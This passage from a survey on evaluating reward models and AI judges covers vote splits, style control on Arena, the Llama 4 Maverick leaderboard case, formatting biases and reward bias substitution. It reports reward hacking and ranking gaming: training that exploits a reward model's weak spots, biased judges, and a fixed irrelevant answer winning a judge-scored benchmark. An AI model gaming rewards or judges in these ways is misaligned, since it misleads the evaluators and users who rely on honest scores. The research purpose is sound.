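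There is still a good argument for testing judges only on pairs with high agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's disputed pairs, about as often as in the pairs with clear agreement. They also studied WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots, and used a reward model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. On 21 of these, people might disagree about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, and in all 21 cases the judge preferred the chatbot that complied. A benchmark with such prompts penalises chatbots for following a cautious but defensible policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving these prompts out of general evaluations.

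A builder who follows this advice can publish the disputed pairs as a separate set. These pairs have no single right answer, but researchers can use them to test whether a judge detects that people disagree or always picks the longer answer.

### Keeping the votes

The builder can keep the proportions of the votes instead of reducing them to one label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this with MultiPref, where the winning answer may have, for example, 75% or 100% of the votes. A judge that only picks a winner can earn the share of votes for its choice. A judge that gives probabilities can lose points for the squared difference between its probability and the share of votes. But four votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer an answer. If 75% of people prefer it, the standard error of its share among four votes is about 22 percentage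 points.

Vote splits are useful for training reward models. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give larger score differences to MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed more. This raised the average score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Using the annotators' own reports of a slight or clear preference raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Using response time did not help, perhaps because annotators also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices.

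Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both an average score and how much people's scores vary. On MultiPref, such a model picked the preferred answer about as often as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at identifying disputed pairs. It scored 0.62 on that task and the ordinary model scored 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5. The vote distribution can thus reveal a difference between reward models that accuracy alone would miss. It does not fix shortcuts, however, because a shared preference for longer answers also shows up in the votes.

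When each prompt has more than two answers, the builder can turn conflicting judgments into ties. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) collected five answers to each prompt for the Chinese benchmark CheemsBench and had different annotators compare overlapping groups of three. If the votes put A above B, B above C and C above A, a program treats the three answers as tied and ranks the others around them. The 2,492 prompts could have produced 24,920 pairs, and 17,600 of them (71%) had a winner after this step. This method keeps more data than a unanimity rule, but some pairs depend on one person's comparison, and the program detects an error only if it creates a contradiction.

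### Asking about correctness and using model judges

Dataset builders can also ask annotators about correctness separately from preference. MultiPref's annotators judged which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, as well as which they preferred overall. Builders can then use the truthfulness votes to test factual judgement and the overall votes to test preference. If length predicts the overall label much better than it predicts the truthfulness label, it probably influences preference more than perceived accuracy.

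The wording of the question may not be enough to separate correctness from overall quality. EmoPrefer's annotators had to choose the description that "more accurately" reflected the person's emotional state, and the source of the descriptions still predicted their choices well. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of correctness matched ratings of overall quality almost perfectly. Correctness may determine quality, or a good overall impression may make an answer seem more correct. To reduce the second effect, the builder can give the correctness question to different annotators and have them check one claim at a time. For EmoPrefer, that could mean asking whether the speaker's voice trembles before showing either full description. This takes longer, but it ties the label to evidence in the video.

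The builder doesn't need a vote when a unit test or known result can settle correctness. If neither a checker nor enough annotators are available, the builder can require two AI judges to agree, as the builders of RewardBench 2 did for its Factuality subset. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they would agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of those labels would be right. But language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

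With that correlation, the two judges would agree on 81% of pairs instead of 68%, which would look like an improvement, but the share of agreed labels that were wrong would rise from 6% to 13%. Choosing judges from different developers may lower the correlation, but the builder still has to measure it. People should check a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss every error the models share.

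## Adjusting public leaderboards for style

The operator of a public leaderboard can't balance the pairs or match their lengths in advance, because visitors type their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Developers can see which kinds of answer win and train their models to write more of them. The best-known site of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It uses a regression to estimate how much differences in style affect the votes, then removes the estimated effect when ranking the models.

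### Adding style to the regression

Arena scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all the votes at once as a logistic regression with one strength, β, for each model. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four style terms:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ turns the sum into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two answers in length, lists, headings or bold text, and each γ is the weight of that difference. The regression estimates β and γ together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

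The regression can separate style from strength because each model's answers vary in length and format. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is unusually long compared with B's, the length weight rises. If each model's answers never varied in length or format, the votes could not show whether a model won because of its style or its substance.

LMSYS scales each difference by the total for the two answers:

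(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the results so that the weights can be compared. If neither answer has a heading, the fraction is 0/0, so the operator has to set it to zero. One heading against none gives a difference of 1, the same as ten against none.

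The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own, scales length differences in another way. According to LMSYS, it divides the raw difference in tokens by the standard deviation of that difference and applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts the same for short answers as for long ones, and very large gaps count little more than large ones.

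### One worked pair

The table shows two invented answers and the weights that LMSYS published.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Scaled difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.249 |
| List items | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Headings | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| Bold passages | 9 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.019 |

For simplicity, suppose each scaled difference equals 1 after normalising. The style terms then add up to 0.323. If the two models are equally strong, A wins with probability σ(0.323), or 58%. The length term alone would give 56%.

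An ordinary Bradley–Terry regression on many pairs like this one would put A about 56 points ahead on the Elo scale. With the style terms added, the two models would tie. If A won 65% of such pairs instead, adding the style terms would shrink its lead from about 108 points to 51.

The weights also depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. A feature can therefore get a large weight because it is correlated with another feature that nobody measured.

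### How the ranking changed

The next table gives overall ranks from August 2024, before and after each adjustment.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

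After the adjustment for style, the leader stayed first, but two small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones fell well below them. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to eleventh.

A fall of twelve places could result from a modest change in score, because the models were close together, as the four-way tie for sixth in the table suggests. Arena now gives each model a "rank spread", the range of ranks that its own and its competitors' confidence intervals allow. A rank change within that range may be noise.

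### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high position on LMArena. The leaderboard had tested a different version from the one Meta released, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version". Testers had noticed that the public model performed quite differently elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions.

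The experimental version fell to fifth with style control switched on. On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles, with their prompts, answers and votes. They contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. LMArena promised to update the policy and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

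According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta said in its defence that the experimental model explored ways of optimising for chat and that the company had never hidden it. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the public model's uneven quality on services that were still setting it up, and denied that the company had trained on test sets.

Style control moved the experimental version by three places, but the public version ranked 30 places lower. If the two were about equally capable, most of their gap came from things the four style terms don't measure, such as tone. Alternatively, the experimental version may have been better at conversation. Either explanation fits the rankings. The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal, so 30 places may exaggerate the gap.

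The case also shows that adjusting the votes does not replace rules about which models can enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published the same month, reviews two million battles and argues more broadly that Chatbot Arena's policies favoured a small group of developers and gave them more room to game the ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if visitors tested the model anonymously before its release. It removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

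### Adding emojis and tone

Also in April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the regression to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructed to ignore the user's messages, sorted the tone of each model's answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in the new ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, about the same as headings, while neutral and negative tones had weights of −0.026 and −0.043. The weight for emojis was almost zero (−0.004), so Maverick's emojis probably won few votes by themselves, though the cheerful tone that came with them may have helped.

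Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles. That figure doesn't account for which models wrote the answers, so it overstates the effect of tone if stronger models also tend to be more cheerful. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me". The best tone therefore depends on the prompt, and a single weight for each tone can't capture that.

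### Format preferences in people and in judges

Developers who want more votes often train their models against a reward model or an AI judge, which can favor some styles more strongly than voters do. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) counted formatting in existing datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. In AlpacaEval comparisons, which GPT-4 judged, the shares were 42.8% and 16.8%. Lists were also more common in winning answers than in losing ones, at 38.8% against 31.7% in the Arena votes and 61.7% against 50.0% in AlpacaEval.

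These counts do not separate the effect of formatting from that of quality, so the researchers also took answers that contained a feature, removed it, and had models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. A judge indifferent to formatting would choose the formatted version half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 and four other models chose it, with ties counted as half.

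| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |

All five models preferred bold text, but they differed sharply on emojis. OffsetBias trained FsfairX further on data meant to remove several biases. The resulting model had a weaker preference for bold but a stronger one for lists, so correcting some biases does not guarantee that others will shrink. The experiment tested only models, so the evidence about people's format preferences is still correlational, and therefore weaker.

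A small amount of data is enough to create such a preference. The researchers removed every answer with bold text or lists from a training set of at most 71,600 pairs, then added pairs in which a formatted answer was chosen over its plain copy. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs at most, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%, and even 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. Language models trained with the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists.

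Judges can have cruder weaknesses too, and a fixed answer unrelated to the question has won on a judge-scored benchmark.

A leaderboard scored by a reward model can correct for style in the reward model instead of in the votes. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model with a separate output for formatting, much as ODIN did for length, and used it to rank eight language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third to first, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth.

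### What the regression cannot separate

Style control relies on votes between answers that differ in many ways at once. In an example from LMSYS, one answer to a reasoning question explains its steps, which makes it longer and may also make it better. If voters reward the explanation, the regression attributes some of that reward to length, and a model that explains its steps more often loses points for something voters valued.

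In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) examined how much style and quality overlap in about 98,000 Arena battles. A regression on eleven text features, including word count and bold text, ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time. In battles between models of nearly equal strength, that figure fell to 58.5%, and the regression's weight on word count fell by 76%. Much of the raw link between length and winning therefore came from stronger models writing longer responses.

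Arena's regression has a term for each model's strength, so it accounts for differences in quality between models but not between answers from the same model. Liu concludes that formatting decides close matches, but the evidence for this is limited, because a score of 58.5% is not far above chance and a better-organised answer may also be a more careful one.

The adjustment also uses one weight for every kind of prompt, so it subtracts as much for a long essay the user asked for as for a padded reply to a factual question, if the scaled differences are equal. Arena found in August 2025 that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and returned its Search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

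An experiment would give better evidence than a regression. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. An operator could show half the voters an answer with headings and bold text, and show the other half the same answer in plain text. Any difference in votes beyond chance would be due to the formatting. Length is harder to randomise, since shortening an answer usually changes what it says.

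### Whether style should count

Some people would object to the adjustment even if it worked perfectly, because this kind of leaderboard is meant to show which answers people like, and a clear layout or friendly tone is part of what they like. Headings, for example, help readers find what they need. On this view, adjusting for style replaces the voters' judgement with the operator's. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

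Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, come close to this position. They describe a bias towards longer, more confident answers with more emojis, but find it hard to separate from genuine preference. They say that many such effects reflect human judgement rather than annotation errors, but that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully. Such votes show which answer looked better at a glance, and a user who relied on that answer might later change their mind.

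The right ranking depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot for the general public has good reason to use the unadjusted ranking, because the public will see the same formatting, but someone choosing a model to write code or extract facts for another program should give more weight to the adjusted one. An operator can publish both, since they come from the same votes. Readers can then see from a large gap between a model's two ranks that its position depends on style.

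### Current practice on three leaderboards

Arena still uses style control. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena's analysis of votes from April to July 2025, found the style weights fairly stable. In May 2026, Arena added two terms to the same regression to correct for biases unrelated to style, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Both apply to battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other corrects for the advantage a model has when its developer also made the model that wrote the earlier turns.

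In July 2026, Arena also began ranking models with reward models based on its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. These reward models could learn the voters' formatting preferences, so they need the same edited-pair tests as any other judge.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally compare their current model's answer with a competitor's. Showdown controls for differences in length, Markdown and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone, but stayed ninth with all three controls.

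Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh place. But Scale AI also found that Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts. Slower answers to those prompts are often better, so controlling for loading time can penalise a model for the reasoning that improved its answer.

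The French public service compar:IA launched in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on French prompts. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, and Termignon and colleagues describe no adjustment for style. They present the ranking as exploratory and educational. They also suggest that slow answers may lose votes, which is the opposite of what Scale AI found.

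The three sites also differ in how much outsiders can check. Scale AI keeps the votes behind its ranking private and waits at least 60 days before sharing similar data, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to its users. compar:IA publishes its conversations and votes, except for about 5% of conversations that may contain personal data, so anyone can fit the style terms that its own ranking leaves out. Arena releases its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. Its July 2025 release of 140,000 conversations included token and Markdown counts, which are enough to calculate the rankings with and without style adjustment and to test whether different style terms would change the order.

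## Checking benchmark scores against the reward model's use

A benchmark free of every known shortcut can still be a poor guide to which reward model to use. Developers want a reward model that picks good answers or trains a good language model, so a benchmark's builder can check whether reward models with higher scores do either task better.

### Two tests of a reward model in use

The test that takes less compute is best-of-N sampling. The reward model selects one of N answers to the same prompt, and a checker or judge grades that answer. This requires no training, and the same N answers can be used to test every reward model.

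Accuracy on pairs and best-of-N results can differ sharply. Suppose 16 of 32 answers to a prompt are correct, and a reward model ranks them above all the wrong answers except one, which it ranks first because of elaborate formatting. The model orders 240 of the 256 correct-wrong pairs correctly (94%), but best-of-32 selects the wrong answer. The chance that the set contains such an answer grows with N.

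The test that takes more compute is to train a language model, called the policy, on the reward model's scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty with weight β usually keeps the policy close to a reference model, typically the one it started from. A bias in the reward model can do more damage in this test than in best-of-N, because training can make the policy write answers it almost never wrote, while best-of-N only chooses among answers the language model already writes.

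### Computing a correlation across reward models

To test a benchmark, researchers take several reward models, record each one's benchmark score and its result in use, and correlate the two. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves. Spearman's uses only the ranks, and without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of reward models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Each reward model is a single data point, however many pairs the benchmark contains.

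*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models prefer the answer that suits a particular user, and its published scores provide a worked example. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of six reward models picked one. The researchers also used PPO to train the small model with each reward model. A larger Qwen model graded all the results on how well they met the user's stated needs.

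| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

For best-of-16, the squared differences in rank add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For PPO they add up to 22, so ρ = 0.37. Two earlier test sets of personal preferences had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. The paper concludes that accuracy on its own benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of a reward model's effect.

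Six reward models are too few to support that, because a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also depends heavily on InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark and second in both tests of use. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from comparing only six models.

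The scores behind these ranks also show that a reward model can improve results when used for selection but worsen them when used for training. The small model's ordinary answers averaged 0.136 out of 1, and selecting with any of the six reward models raised that score. PPO with Skywork-V2-3B or InternLM2-20B lowered it to 0.093 and 0.077, respectively. The researchers had set β to zero, so no penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

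### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained models. The human part of their two-part benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with answers from 20 language models and votes from 6,120 people.

The correctness part uses prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt, and the tests' own checkers marked them. The team generally discarded prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with a correct and a wrong answer from the same model. The wrong answers are therefore ordinary mistakes, and a reward model can't pick the correct answer by recognizing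 which model wrote it.

Length can still be a shortcut. The results include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. It was right on 48% to 52% of pairs in four of the subjects but only 31% in coding. If few coding pairs are tied in length, always picking the shorter program would score about 69%, higher than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the same table.

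For the training test, Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a randomly drawn position in the ranking became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained copies and three models without this training.

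The best trained model scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine scored between 1172 and 1176, so training on those reward models' choices had brought no measurable gain. Those four reward models included Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in RM-Bench's 2024 results, and Nemotron-340B-Reward, which was within a point of it. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but this correlation is less reliable because the team had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, which narrowed the range.

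Accuracy on the human pairs correlated most strongly with the votes (Pearson correlation of about 0.77). How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the votes. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it measures agreement on each pair, whereas a ranking averages over many pairs. A reward model's lowest score across prompt types was also more informative than its average, perhaps because training exploits whatever the reward model judges worst.

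Some of the human pairs' predictive value may come from style. The pairs and the final votes came from the same site, so a reward model that favored long or formatted answers, as the site's visitors did, would do well on both. When the team adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations for the human pairs fell slightly, while those for the correctness pairs did not change.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and even that is optimistic, because the team compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt type and highlighted the best. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.60 between average accuracy on the correctness pairs and the Arena scores, which drops to 0.33 without the top reward model, Athene-RM-70B.

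### RewardBench 2 in selection and training

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N on a much larger scale. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and 113 reward models each selected the answer they scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. The 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 reward models are treated as independent, but they are not fully independent because many share training data or a base model.

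The Factuality subset correlated most strongly with the results, while Focus and Ties correlated less. Malik and colleagues explain that Focus and Ties cover skills that none of the seven tests measures. UNMASK's search found the most surface patterns in these two subsets, which could also weaken the correlation.

Benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of training, where a higher score brought no clear benefit above a modest level. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, averaging around the 60.3 that Tulu's developers had reached with DPO.

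That held only when the reward model suited the language model. When the reward model came from a different line of models, such as one built on Llama's instruction-tuned version, PPO often failed to improve Tulu even if the reward model's benchmark score was among the highest. Reward models also did much worse when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A less severe β did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model. Leaderboards can help by listing each reward model's base model and training data next to its score.

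### Whether more answers per prompt help

A benchmark with several answers per prompt resembles best-of-N selection more closely than a benchmark with pairs does. Wen and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting five answers to each prompt in CheemsBench. Besides accuracy, they report exact match, the share of prompts for which a reward model orders every pair correctly. On prompts from public datasets, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered 75% of pairs correctly, but its exact match was only 33%. Exact match is stricter than best-of-N, which depends only on the answer ranked first.

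Refining a benchmark may improve its predictions only slightly. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by several of the CheemsBench researchers, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and treated each in turn as the standard of true quality for the others (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024). RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. Refinements such as more answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

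### What can happen when a developer removes one bias

These correlations are calculated across different reward models, but a developer who corrects a bias in one reward model needs to know whether the corrected version will train a better language model than the original did. In a May 2026 paper, Lamparth and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't show this because it tests the reward model on the wrong set of answers.

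They distinguish two distributions of answers. The audit distribution consists of the answers on which the developer measures the reward model, such as those in a benchmark. The policy-induced distribution consists of the answers that the language model writes after training. For a given β, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ reference model's probability × e^(reward / β)

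With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Training therefore also increases any feature that tends to occur with a rewarded one in the reference model's answers. If the reference model's long answers also tend to be its confident ones, rewarding length will make answers more confident too.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing the language models trained before and after it. They compare the true quality of the answers and spurious features other than the one the correction targets.

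| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Reward bias substitution, which gives the paper its title, means that training pressure has moved from the corrected feature to another one. Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality, as length sometimes does. To tell these apart, the developer can apply the correction at several partial strengths. If a weaker correction improves quality, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

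### Why benchmark scores cannot identify the outcome

The proof uses an example with three features: length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, and the corrected reward leaves length out. In the benchmark's answers, the three features are unrelated. The example then pairs this one reward model with four reference models, whose answers differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. With β = 1, and each feature measured in standard deviations, the correction has these effects:

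| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the reference model's longer answers tend to be worse, so quality rises once training stops rewarding length. In the last row, its longer answers tend to be better, so quality falls. All four cases have the same benchmark answers, the same two sets of reward scores and the same true quality for every benchmark answer. Any score calculated from these is therefore also the same, whether it is plain accuracy, accuracy on length-matched pairs or a correlation with true quality.

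The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious feature. Confidence falls in the third row, although the term "substitution" suggests that the language model has begun to exploit confidence instead of length. If the correlation between length and confidence had the opposite sign, confidence would rise, and the proof would still work.

The result also depends on the benchmark's answers differing from the reference model's. If the developer samples the benchmark's answers from the reference model and knows β, they can weight each answer by e^(reward / β) to estimate the effect of training. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the reference model rarely writes. Still, being able to make the estimate is a good reason to include pairs written by the language model the developer plans to train.

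Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward keeps the answers in the same order, so accuracy stays the same, but it affects training as much as halving β would. A correction can unintentionally change the spread of the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation before and after the correction.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

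The proof shows that substitution is possible. To see whether it happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues ran the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

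They ran 600 training steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. They tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also gave a probability that the answer was right.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
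| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at its strongest it also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points. Calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, also rose. Neither change occurred without the penalty, and anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned an answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

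Most of the overconfidence came from the loss of accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and only 4 of those came from higher stated confidence. So it is unclear whether training moved from rewarding length to rewarding confidence, or whether the pressure to be brief damaged the model's answers in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers from the trained models. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one reward model and one small language model.

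### Published fixes by the same standard

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length with best-of-64 selection. One, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), estimates how reward varies with length across all answers and subtracts the trend. Averaged over five reward models, it cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on prompts from AlpacaEval. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model, though the average over all five fell by less than a percentage point. A length probe on preference pairs avoids the problem of pooling answers to different prompts, because both answers in a pair share a prompt.

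Fein, Lamparth and their co-authors had developed the other correction, which removes a length signal from inside the reward model. It reduced the correlation within prompts and improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models on the AlpacaEval prompts, but made the selected answers worse for the fifth.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish success as they define it. Five showed true quality falling in some setting, including two where it fell only in the retest. Another 12 tested the resulting language model or its selected answers and reported better quality, but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on quality in use. Many of these methods may still work despite the gap in evidence.

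Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to test a corrected reward model with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, using at least two reference models from different model families. Developers should report the change in quality along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should use different criteria from the reward model, or it may share the model's errors. Even then, developers can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

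A recent method for training reward models shows how far typical evidence falls short. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give less weight to training pairs on which the reward model seems to be using a shortcut. Simple rules first produce copies of the chosen answer with plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, the method measures how much these edits change the reward model's lead for the chosen answer over the rejected one:

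sensitivity = average change in the lead + penalty × share of copies that lose

weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

If the lead falls from 1.2 to 0.8 points, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. With a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, this weighting raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% and Normal accuracy from 74.4% to 78.2%. Easy accuracy barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%, so the method did not simply reverse the bias. On RewardBench 2, the score rose from 63.5 to 66.1, but a larger reward model gained only 0.1 points.

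When the researchers instead fixed the weights before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Removing suspicious pairs from a training set in advance could do similar harm, because which pairs encourage a shortcut may depend on what the reward model has already learned.

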